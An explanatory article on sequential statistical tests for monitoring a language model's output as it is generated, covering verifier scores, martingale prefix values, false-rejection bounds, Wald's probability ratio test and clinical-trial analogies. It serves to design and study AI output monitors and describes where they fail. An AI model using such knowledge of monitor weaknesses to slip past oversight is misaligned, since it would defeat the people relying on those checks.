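# Sequential tests for stopping or resampling a language model's output partway through

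## Judging a text before it is finished

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in small pieces called tokens. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. One special token ends the output, and it can be drawn at any step. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes an equivalent process in which the model flips a weighted coin before each token. The coin lands on "stop" with the probability of the end token, and the model draws an ordinary token only if the coin lands on "continue". The length of an output is therefore random.

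A language model generates text piece by piece, so an overseer (sometimes a person, usually another program) can inspect the text and stop it before it is complete. Stopping early saves computation when the output was heading for a wrong answer, and it can keep harmful text from reaching a reader. But the overseer has to judge the whole text from only part of it. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with data that arrive one observation at a time, has a well-developed theory of when to stop in such cases and what to conclude.

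### A ten-step solution

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, describe three attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, a competition problem whose answer is 97. One attempt reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another ruled out 97 because the model wrote that dividing 6,241 by 97 leaves 13, when it leaves 33. That attempt finished after 3,032 tokens with 353, which is not a factor. The third was still testing small primes one by one when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, with no answer.

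Suppose a solution to this problem has ten steps, and the slip, if it happens, is in step four. The text written so far is called the prefix. At a checkpoint after each step, a verifier scores the prefix, say from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more promising text. This gives ten verifier scores, S₁ to S₁₀. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Y is known only after step ten, when someone can compare the final answer with the correct one, 97.

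At step four the overseer has only a prefix containing a wrong remainder and four verifier scores, perhaps 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. It does not yet have Y. The last score may be low because of the error, or because the step has an odd layout that the verifier scores badly. Even if the error caused the drop, the model may still correct it by recomputing the remainder in step six.

The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to rate text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that rates a complete response, and a process reward model as one that rates each reasoning step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present process reward models as a remedy for the older practice of judging only final answers.

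Taking scores from the generating model itself requires less computation, because it has already computed how probable each of its tokens was. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources of scores on mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small open model. When monitors were allowed to wrongly flag up to about 30% of good solutions, those that used a process reward model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught around half.

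### What an overseer can do at a checkpoint

The overseer can let the model continue, which takes another step and yields another score. It can discard the whole prefix and sample again from the prompt; because sampling is random, the new attempt will usually differ. It can also resample from a checkpoint, which in the example means keeping steps one to three, which are sound, and sampling only what follows. This works if the fault lies after the checkpoint, but if the model misread the problem in step two, every new continuation will build on that misreading.

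The overseer can also accept a solution early. For example, when the task is to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, any such factor must leave remainder 1 on division by 16, so 17 is the only candidate below 97. Once the solution has correctly eliminated 17 and confirmed 97, the remaining steps only use more compute.

Schirmer and colleagues mention passing a low-scoring case to a stronger verifier or a human reviewer before taking any of these actions. This makes sense when the first verifier uses little compute and is somewhat unreliable.

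### Two ways to be wrong

The null hypothesis is that the output will turn out good (Y = 1), so abandoning an output means rejecting the null. The overseer can make a false rejection, which abandons a solution that would have ended with 97, or a missed failure, which lets a solution run until it ends with 353. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer abandons at some checkpoint, and alpha is the highest rate the operator will tolerate. Power is the share of bad outputs that the overseer abandons at some checkpoint.

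*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also counts a false alarm if the evidence crosses the threshold at any step, however many steps the output has. The paper points out that a rule that never rejects anything has a false alarm rate of zero but also no power, so neither number is very useful without the other. An operator who is more worried about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses so that the guarantee applies to that error instead.

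A false rejection wastes the discarded tokens and requires more to generate a replacement, which may fail where the original would have succeeded. The size of this loss depends on the model. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Schirmer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26%. If those were the chances of success on every problem, replacing a good solution would take an average of 1.1 new attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly four with Mistral.

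False rejections are also hard to notice. An abandoned solution never gets its Y, so the operator's logs don't show which abandoned solutions would have been good. Measuring the false rejection rate requires a calibration set, a batch of outputs that all ran to the end.

A missed failure wastes the tokens of the remaining steps and lets a bad output through. That may be only a little wasted computation if something checks the final answer anyway. But if a user acts on a wrong answer or reads harmful instructions, the resulting harm matters more than the tokens. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a subtler harm, a false sense of security, in which people relax because a monitor is running.

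A false rejection rate of 5% means that 5% of good outputs are rejected, not that 5% of rejections are mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the overseer rejects 5% of good solutions and 80% of bad ones (a power of 80%). If the model succeeds 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 solutions the overseer rejects 45 of the 900 good ones and 80 of the 100 bad ones, so more than a third of its rejections are mistakes. If the model succeeds 26% of the time, the overseer rejects 13 good solutions and 592 bad ones, so only about 2% of its rejections are mistakes.

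### From ammunition to patients

The mathematics for handling these two errors as data arrive dates from the Second World War. The US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and count the results at the end. A Navy captain objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see the answer long before then and that the remaining rounds were wasted, according to Milton Friedman's account, which Coleman reprints in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, both at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, a restricted 1943 report contained a preliminary version of Wald's test.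 Wald (1945) made the theory public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or takes another observation. Peter Armitage and others later brought sequential methods to clinical trials, where stopping early can spare patients an inferior treatment. An unfinished text resembles a trial under way because evidence accumulates in order, each further piece takes resources to obtain, and anyone who stops early never sees the final result.

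The likeness is close enough that Jiang and colleagues apply survival analysis, a standard tool of medical statistics, to token counts. They treat the attempt that hit the limit of 4,096 tokens like a patient who is still alive when a study closes. Its eventual outcome is unknown, so counting it as either a success or a failure would be a mistake. The likeness is imperfect because one patient's recovery normally doesn't affect the next patient's, whereas each step a model writes in a solution depends on all the earlier ones.

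### Why repeated checks are dangerous

Suppose each of the ten checks, taken alone, wrongly rejects 5% of good solutions, and the checks err independently. A good solution then passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Out of 1,000 solutions that would have reached 97, the overseer therefore rejects about 400, whereas a single check would reject about 50.

In practice, scores at different checkpoints are dependent. Each prefix contains the earlier ones, and a verifier that gives a low score to an unusual but valid method will probably do so at every checkpoint. If ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of good solutions, the total rejected can range from 5%, when they all reject the same solutions, to 50%, when each rejects different ones. The upper limit is the union bound, which is the sum of the separate rates and holds under any pattern of dependence. Independent checks would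 reject 40%, so dependence can raise the total as well as lower it.

Repeated tests in a clinical trial show one kind of dependence for which false positive rates have been calculated. When a statistician repeatedly tests the accumulating data at the 5% level, every later test includes the early patients, so the tests overlap heavily. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) lists the resulting rates for several numbers of tests. The rate for ten tests comes from a two-page note that Klim McPherson published in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the note's history.

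| Checks, each at 5% | Accumulating trial data | Independent checks | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | nearly 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 100% |

Because the looks overlap, repeated testing raises the total error much less than it otherwise would, but with unlimited looks even the trial column climbs to 100%. A stricter significance level at each look can keep the total down. McPherson calculated that ten looks at a level of 1.07% each keep it at 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, similarly advised cancer researchers planning up to ten analyses to stop only for a difference significant at 1%. The union bound, which assumes nothing about dependence, would allow only 0.5% per look. Accounting for the overlap therefore roughly doubles the error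 allowed at each look, and there are better ways to divide the total than equally.

People who run experiments on websites call the same hazard "peeking". Liu (2023), in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*, distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of multiple comparisons, in which someone runs many different tests and reports the one that came out significant. Overseeing a ten-step solution involves peeking because the overseer repeatedly tests the same hypothesis.

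The figures in the trial column don't carry over directly to text, because a process reward model's successive scores may overlap more or less than successive trial averages do, and outputs differ in length. If each step gets an independent check with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good solution, a good three-step solution has a 14% chance of being rejected and a thirty-step one has a 79% chance. A rule that doesn't adjust for the number of checks will therefore reject good long solutions more often than good short ones. The safe approach is to count how many finished outputs that ended well would have triggered the rule at any checkpoint.

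Sadhuka and colleagues report such a count for a naive rule on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The rule abandoned a run whenever the verifier's score, which was meant to approximate the probability of success, fell below 0.4. It rejected 60% of the good runs, not the 40% or less that someone might expect from the threshold. Repeated checking cannot fully explain this, because a score threshold of 0.4 does not guarantee a 40% rejection rate even at a single check. Correcting the scores to match observed success rates did not reliably solve the problem.

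### Three questions about stopping

Research on stopping language models deals with at least three different questions, in vocabulary so similar that they are easy to confuse.

Sequential tests can also decide how many finished outputs to sample. Many systems generate several complete answers to a prompt, then either keep the one with the highest reward (best-of-N) or take a majority vote over the final answers. The test decides whether another answer is worth the extra computation. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, call this decision orthogonal to work on how to produce or select the candidates. Their alpha limits the chance of certifying an answer that the model would not give more than half the time, which is a different mistake from the one above. A model that usually gives the same wrong answer will therefore pass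 the test quickly. In *AERA* (2026), "prefix" means a set of complete responses rather than the beginning of one, and the checkpoints come after 4, 8, 16 and up to 128 responses.

Another question is whether the text written so far already contains what is needed, such as whether the solution has established 97 by step seven. Harmful content is similar, because once a prefix contains usable instructions for making a poison, later text cannot remove them.

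Whether an unfinished output will end badly depends on text the model has not yet written. The model may fail after a flawless prefix if the hard part of the problem lies ahead, and it may recover from an arithmetic error if it tends to recheck its work. The chance of success also depends on which model continues the text. The same four steps might usually lead to a correct answer with Claude Haiku 4.5 but not with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The overseer therefore needs the probability of a bad ending given both the prefix and the model.

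## The chance that an unfinished output ends well

One minus the probability of a bad ending is the prefix value. At checkpoint t it is

Vₜ = P(Y = 1 given the prefix at t),

where the same model writes the rest of the text with the same settings. Before the first token, V₀ is the model's ordinary success rate on the prompt. Once the text is complete nothing is left to chance, so V equals Y and is either 1 or 0. If the final reward is a grade instead of a pass or fail, V is the expected grade.

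The value therefore depends on the settings as well as the model. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a chain of reasoning as a failure if it loops or runs out of tokens before reaching an answer, so a lower token limit can reduce the value of every prefix. In *TRACE*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that act in turns and get a response from their environment after each one, so the value also depends on those responses.

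### Why the value cannot be expected to rise

Suppose V is 0.2 after the slip in step four. In step five, the model recomputes the remainder with probability 0.25, which raises V to 0.65. Otherwise it builds on the wrong remainder and V falls to 0.05. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same as V before step five.

This is no accident of the numbers. By the law of total expectation, the chance of success now is the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to take that step:

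E[Vₜ₊₁ given the prefix at t] = Vₜ.

A sequence with this property is a martingale, a mathematical model of a fair game. The same identity holds over longer stretches. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's success rate from the prompt is the average value of the prefixes it writes, weighted by how often it writes them.

A prefix's true value of 0.2 already includes the chance that the output recovers, so it makes no sense to count that chance again as a reason to keep the prefix. One in five of these outputs will end at 1, and the rest will end at 0. At most a quarter can reach 0.8 at any point, because four in five of those that do will succeed, and if more than a quarter reached it, more than one in five would succeed overall.

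The property also gives a simple check on a verifier. If outputs that score 0.2 at one checkpoint average 0.3 at the next, the scores are not prefix values. The check has to include all outputs, because V necessarily rises on average among those that end well. *TPPO* (2026) explains this rise by showing that each new token multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio, the token's probability in outputs that will succeed divided by its probability in outputs that will fail.

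*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding reasoning paths whose quality is expected to increase at every step. This is consistent with the chance of success having an expected change of zero under ordinary sampling, because the method selects among candidate steps instead of drawing one at random. It also measures quality by the model's confidence in simulated continuations, which can be high for a wrong answer. However, the measured expected change in quality on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older small model, was negative on both correct paths (−0.458) and incorrect ones (−1.027).

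### How many good outputs a threshold can lose

An overseer that knew V could abandon each output at the first checkpoint where V is at or below some threshold γ (gamma), say 0.1. Each output that it abandons at checkpoint three has at most a 10% chance of ending well, so on average at most a tenth of them would have. The same goes for the outputs it abandons at checkpoint four. These are different outputs, because the overseer can abandon an output only once. Adding up over all the checkpoints gives, on average,

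good outputs lost ≤ γ × outputs abandoned.

The number of checkpoints does not appear in the bound. An output reaches checkpoint four only if V stayed above 0.1 at the first three, but V₄ already accounts for this selection because the prefix at checkpoint four contains the earlier prefixes. The general result is the martingale stopping theorem. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi et al., 2026) states it for text generation and points out that a maximum output length satisfies the theorem's condition that the process must stop by some fixed time. The paper's martingale is a model's accumulated error in predicting tokens, but the theorem applies equally to V.

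Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs would end well and the overseer, with γ at 0.1, abandons 300. At most 30 of those 300 are good, which is 3% of all outputs and 5% of the good ones. The overseer therefore abandons at least 270 of the 400 bad outputs, so the power is at least 67.5%.

An operator doesn't know in advance how many outputs the rule will abandon, but the success rate sets a limit. At least nine tenths of the abandoned outputs must be bad, and only 400 bad ones exist, so the overseer can abandon at most 444 and lose at most 44 good ones, or 7.4%. For a success rate p, the false rejection rate is at most

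γ(1 − p) / ((1 − γ)p).

With the success rates that Schirmer and colleagues found on MATH, a threshold of 0.1 could discard at most 1.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5's good solutions, but up to 32% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's. A weak model produces many prefixes with low values, and a larger share of its few successes may pass through them.

A threshold on V limits the proportion of good outputs among those abandoned. False rejection rates accumulate over repeated checks, but this limit stays the same. If at most 10% of the outputs abandoned at each check are good, then at most 10% of all abandoned outputs are good. Extra checks can still lose more good outputs, but the overseer abandons at least nine bad outputs for each good one.

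Tan and colleagues tried a rule of this form on three small open models that reason about images, Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. A simple statistical model uses the Qwen model's internal state to estimate, at regular intervals, the chance that the reasoning will end in the right answer. The system abandons the reasoning the first time the estimate is below 0.118. If the estimates were perfect, at most 11.8% of the abandoned chains of reasoning would have ended correctly, but the share could be higher if some estimates are too low.

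### Why calibrating each checkpoint is not enough

The usual way to make a verifier's scores behave like probabilities is to calibrate them at each checkpoint, so that 10% of the outputs that score 0.1 there end well. The bound on lost outputs does not follow. Here are fifteen outputs and two checks:

| Outputs | Score at first check | Score at second check | Number that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
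| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | higher | 1 |
| 5 | higher | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose ten outputs score 0.1 at the first check and ten score 0.1 at the second, with five bad outputs appearing in both groups. Each group contains one good output, so the score is perfectly calibrated at both checks. But an overseer that abandons any output scoring 0.1 abandons fifteen in total, and two of those, or 13.3%, are good.

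At the second check, the five outputs that score 0.1 for the second time are all bad, while one in five of those that score 0.1 for the first time is good. The score is 0.1 for both groups, but an estimate that also used the first score would be 0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The overseer has already abandoned the first group, so it can only abandon outputs from the second, which are better than their score indicates.

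More checks make an overseer more likely to abandon good outputs, even when the scores are calibrated at every checkpoint. Suppose nine bad outputs score 0.1 at all ten checkpoints, and one good output also scores 0.1 at each checkpoint, a different one each time. The scores are calibrated because one in ten of the outputs scoring 0.1 is good. But an overseer who abandons any output that scores 0.1 will abandon nineteen outputs, ten of them good. This may partly explain why recalibrating the scores did not reliably fix the naive threshold rule that Sadhuka and colleagues tested.

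Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, work out what calibration requires when a forecaster keeps updating a forecast of the same event. Each forecast must match the frequency of the event given that forecast and all the earlier ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale, and they propose a statistical test for it. A cruder check is whether successive changes in the forecasts are uncorrelated, as *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) explains they must be for calibrated forecasts.

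*StopLoss* (2026) avoids the problem by using whole runs to set its stopping threshold. It scores an AI agent's run at each checkpoint, with higher scores when failure looks more likely. It takes the highest score from each successful run, then sets a single threshold that no more than a chosen share of these maxima can reach. With a 5% target, the threshold would stop at most three of its 74 usable successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This limits the share of successful runs stopped across all checkpoints, whether or not the scores are calibrated. It doesn't limit the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded.

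### What judging early costs

An overseer that stops at V = 0.2 and predicts failure will be wrong for one output in five. Waiting would reduce this error by an amount that follows from the martingale property. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) derives that amount for any stopping rule that uses only the text so far.

The gap between the final value and the value at the stop is the sum of all the changes that the overseer didn't wait to see. Squaring this sum produces the square of each change, plus the products of changes at different steps. The products average out to zero, because by the time of the later change the earlier one is already known, and the later change averages zero whatever came before. Only the squares remain:

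E[(V at the end − V at the stop)²] = E[sum of the squared changes after the stop].

Zou and colleagues prove that when the finished text determines Y, the expected sum of squared changes in V after any prefix is V(1 − V), where V is the value at that prefix. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *BRIAR* for the whole text from the prompt onwards, and note that this expected sum is at most 1/4, which it reaches when V is 0.5 at the prompt.

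At V = 0.2, the variance of the final outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the example, step five moves V to 0.65 with probability 0.25 or to 0.05 with probability 0.75, so the expected squared change is 0.25 × 0.45² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.0675. On average, that step removes 42% of the variance. A short recomputation can reveal more about the outcome than a thousand tokens of restatement, so the number of tokens left is a poor guide to whether waiting is worthwhile.

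The model's uncertainty about its next token is also a poor guide. Yang and colleagues observe that models are often uncertain how to word a redundant recheck of an answer when V is already close to 1. Zou and colleagues found that many prompts and prefixes in HotpotQA runs by Qwen3-8B had success rates near 0 or 1, so further text would add little information about whether the output will succeed.

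Zhu, Liu and Zhu also give a simpler upper limit for when V is unknown. If the expected squared change at each unseen step is at most ε, the loss from stopping is at most ε times the expected number of steps remaining. In practice, their method stops when its highest token scores have not changed for a set number of tokens. They assume that later changes are then likely to be small, but a solution that opens with a long stretch of routine algebra could meet the condition just before the hard step.

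### Estimating the value by finishing the text many times

A real model has too many possible continuations to compute V exactly, but an experimenter can estimate it by having the model finish the same prefix K times and taking the share of results that are good. This share equals V on average, with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K). With 16 continuations and V = 0.5, the standard error is 0.125, so the estimate could easily be about 0.4 or 0.6. At V = 0.1, it is 0.075, which is three-quarters of V. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

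Hu and colleagues used this method with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 22 hard problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. They cut solutions off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps and sampled 16 continuations from each of 600 prefixes, 9,600 in all. The model wrote the prefixes at a temperature of 1.0 and the continuations at 0.7. A lower temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens less often, so the estimates describe more conservative sampling than the model used for the prefixes. This difference matters little for ranking prefixes, which was their aim. An overseer that wanted the bound on lost outputs would need to use the same temperature for both.

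Sampling continuations also takes far too much computation for routine oversight. A ten-step solution has nine checkpoints before the end, with nine steps remaining after the first, eight after the second and so on, 45 in total. Deciding whether to finish one solution by sampling sixteen continuations from each checkpoint therefore takes 720 steps, as many as 72 complete solutions.

The bound also does not carry over to noisy estimates of V, and repeated checks make a mistaken stop more likely. Suppose V stays at 0.3 throughout, and the overseer abandons the output whenever at most one of 16 fresh continuations succeeds. The chance of this happening is only 2.6% at any one check, but 23% over ten checks. The abandoned outputs would have ended well 30% of the time, three times as often as a threshold of 0.1 is supposed to allow.

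Continuations are more useful ahead of time, for auditing a threshold or labelling the data that trains a model to predict V. Signals that take less compute may be weak substitutes. Hu and colleagues compared 21 such signals, including several that used the correct answer, with estimates of V based on 16 continuations each. The best signal was the model's average uncertainty about its next token, but its rank correlation with the estimates was only −0.229 among prefixes for the same problem. Noise in the estimates probably accounts for some of this weakness.

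### Conditional power in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have long used a quantity similar to prefix value called conditional power, which is the probability that a trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982), in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed stopping a trial early when a probability of this kind shows that the final result is nearly certain, a practice known as stochastic curtailment.

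*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee that comes with stopping a trial when its conditional power is low. Suppose a trial of an effective drug has a 10% chance of missing the effect, and the statistician stops it if conditional power ever falls to 0.2. Even with continuous monitoring, the chance of missing the effect rises to at most 0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 12.5%. This is another form of the bound on lost outputs. At least 80% of the stopped trials would have missed the effect anyway, and only 10% of all trials would miss it without the rule, so the rule stops at most 12.5% of trials. At most a fifth of those, or 2.5% of all trials, would have found the effect.

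The guarantee holds only if the statistician calculates conditional power from the effect that the trial's designers originally expected. Many people instead assume the current trend will continue, which can give a very different answer. Ortega-Villa and colleagues give the example of a trial with 85% planned power that shows only a slight benefit halfway through. Its conditional power is 0.36 under the original assumption and 0.01 under the current trend. Early trends are noisy, so the more often a rule checks them, the more likely it is to stop a trial because of noise. With six looks, stopping when conditional power under the current trend falls below 0.2 raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 30.6%.

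Something similar happened in LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the drug nintedanib for lung cancer. In March 2011, with about half the planned events recorded, conditional power under the current trend was 0.103, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. The final analysis the following year found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the original assumption would have been 0.62. Relying on the current trend was probably not the only reason the interim calculation and the final result differed, because the interim analysis used the investigators' own assessments of disease progression and the final one used a central review.

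Halperin, Lan and colleagues (1982), in *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials*, acknowledged that their results depended on what they assumed about future data. An overseer of a language model has an advantage here because, with enough computing power, they can sample from the process that will produce the rest of the text. But a trial is simpler than a text, which has a different state for every possible wording. When each patient either responds or doesn't, the state of the trial is little more than a few counts, and a statistician can calculate conditional power exactly by working backwards from the last patient, as *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes* does.

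Ortega-Villa and colleagues also describe reverse conditional power, which is the share of trials ending with a barely significant result that would have looked at least as bad as the current trial does at this point. It takes the final result as given, so it requires no assumption about the drug's effect. Stopping when this share drops below 2.5% raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to only 11.2% over six looks. For text, the counterpart is the share of good outputs that score as low as the current one at the same checkpoint. A calibration set gives this share directly, without an estimate of V, but errors could accumulate faster if successive scores overlap less than trial data do.

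## Testing two hypotheses as the text grows

Estimating V takes too many continuations for routine oversight, but the overseer already has the verifier scores. Wald's sequential probability ratio test turns these scores into a decision, using how often each score occurs in good outputs and in bad ones. After each step, the overseer computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the scores so far for a bad output divided by their probability for a good one. The overseer rejects the output if the ratio is high, accepts it if the ratio is low, and otherwise waits for another step.

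### Wald's test

Suppose a checker flags 10% of the steps in good outputs and 30% of the steps in bad ones. The likelihood ratio of bad to good starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 3 because a flag is three times as probable in a bad output. A clean step has probability 0.7 in a bad output and 0.9 in a good one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It therefore takes more than four clean steps to cancel one flag. Statisticians usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, so a flag adds 1.10 and a clean step subtracts 0.25.

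Wald derived two boundaries from alpha and a second tolerated error rate, beta, which is the share of bad outputs that the test may accept:

reject when the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α,

accept when the ratio is at most β/(1 − α).

With alpha at 0.05 and beta at 0.10, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. The overseer rejects after three flags in a row, which raise the ratio to 27, and accepts after nine clean steps in a row, which lower it to 0.104.

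The upper boundary limits false rejections because any record of flags and clean steps that leads to a rejection has a ratio of at least 18. Such a record occurs at least 18 times as often among bad outputs as among good ones. Since this holds for every such record, the share of bad outputs that the test rejects is at least 18 times the share of good outputs that it rejects. If it rejects 90% of the bad ones, it can reject at most 5% of the good ones. The same argument at the lower boundary limits the bad outputs that the test accepts.

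The power may not be exactly 90%, because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In the example, the third flag takes it to 27, past the boundary of 18. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the guarantees that still hold with Wald's boundaries. The false rejection rate is at most α/(1 − β), the share of missed failures is at most β/(1 − α), and the two together are at most α + β. In the example, these limits are 5.6%, 10.5% and 15%. An operator who needs a false rejection rate of no more than 5% can reject at 1/α = 20 and accept at β = 0.10, which takes slightly longer on average.

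Wald also found a formula for the expected length of the test. The average final logarithm of the ratio equals its average change per step multiplied by the average number of steps. This holds even though the scores determine when the test stops, because the decision to look at step seven, for example, is made before that step's score is known. In a bad output, the average change is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154. The logarithm ends near 2.89 (the logarithm of 18) in 90% of bad outputs and near −2.25 (the logarithm of 0.105) in the other 10%, so it averages 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.154 gives about 15 steps. The same calculation for good outputs gives an average change of −0.116, a final average of −1.99 and about 17 steps.

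A test with a fixed number of steps would need 33 to meet the same two error rates, and it would reject at seven or more flags. Wald's test takes about half as many steps on average. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports a reduction of 50% or more in many cases.

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect that a test could be shorter for bad outputs if it were longer for good ones. The theorem assumes that both distributions are known, that observations are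 independent and identically distributed, and that the test has no limit on its length.

### What happens in ten steps

The expected lengths of 15 and 17 steps are longer than the whole ten-step solution. Working through every possible sequence of flags gives the position after step ten:

| After ten steps | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1% | 28% |
| Accepted | 39% | 4% |
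| Undecided | 60% | 68% |

If the overseer lets the undecided outputs through, the power is 28%, far below the 90% the boundaries were designed for. The false rejection rate is also well below the permitted 5%, so most of the permitted error goes unused.

A test needs different boundaries when the length has a known limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, studied when to stop paying people to label the same image. They proved that with a maximum number of labels, the best boundaries stay the same or move closer together as the limit approaches, because waiting is worth less when few labels remain. This result is harder to apply to text because the model can draw the end token at any step.

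A better checker would help more. If it flagged 5% of steps in good outputs and 50% in bad ones, Wald's formula would give an average of about four steps before a decision for good outputs and three for bad ones. The formula is rough here because a single flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten.

### Where generated text breaks the other assumptions

Successive scores are not independent, and treating them as if they were can cause severe errors. Suppose 4% of good outputs have an unusual layout that makes the checker flag every step, and the checker flags 6.25% of steps in the rest, so it still flags 10% of steps in good outputs overall. An overseer who multiplies by 3 for each flag will reach 27 after three steps of any output with this layout, and reject it. But about 4.0% of good outputs open with three flags, compared with 2.7% of bad outputs if flags in bad outputs are independent.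 The correct ratio is therefore about 0.67, which makes three opening flags weak evidence that the output is good.

The problem here is multiplying separate ratios. Wald's boundaries still work with dependent observations if the overseer computes one likelihood ratio for the whole record. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the inequalities that limit the errors still hold in that case, but the formulas for the test's expected length do not.

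The overseer also has to estimate the two distributions from finished outputs, and the distributions can change with the model, the prompts or the verifier. If the verifier flags 15% of the steps in good outputs on a new kind of problem, instead of 10%, the test rejects 3.9% of those outputs within ten steps, nearly four times as many as before.

The most awkward assumption is that one of the hypotheses is already true when the test begins. A projectile design is already better or worse than another before anyone fires the first round, but a solution that will go wrong in step four may be sound until then. At a prefix with V = 0.5, even a perfect checker could not tell how the output will end.

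The hypotheses still make sense if they describe whole outputs. Under the null, the scores come from the population of outputs that end well, and under the alternative, from the population that end badly. An experimenter can sample both populations by letting outputs finish. The distributions then differ from step to step, since early scores in the two populations tend to look alike, and so Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem no longer applies. Accepting early also becomes risky. Nine clean steps would end the checking, and an error in step ten would go unnoticed. Scoring one more step usually costs little, so an overseer can drop the lower boundary and keep checking until it rejects the output or the output ends. (A test for a change partway through is another option.)

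Some tests on generated text meet most of the assumptions. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, test whether a person or a model wrote a text. A watermarked model picks each token using secret random numbers, and a detector that holds the key can recover the number attached to each token. In text written by a person, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the null distribution is known by design. Which hypothesis is true is also fixed before the first word. Neither condition holds for a verifier that tries to predict the outcome of a mathematical solution.

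### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Without a lower boundary, the overseer rejects an output as soon as the ratio reaches a threshold and otherwise lets it finish. This rule's false rejection rate has an upper bound that is the same for any number of steps, whether or not the scores are independent.

In a good output, a flag has probability 0.1 and multiplies the ratio by 3, and a clean step has probability 0.9 and multiplies it by 7/9. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The average is 1 for any pair of distributions, as long as good outputs can produce every score that bad outputs can. This is because each multiplier is a bad-output probability divided by a good-output probability, so weighting it by the good-output probability gives the bad-output probability, and the bad-output probabilities add up to 1. The same calculation works for dependent scores if each multiplier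 uses probabilities conditional on all the earlier scores.

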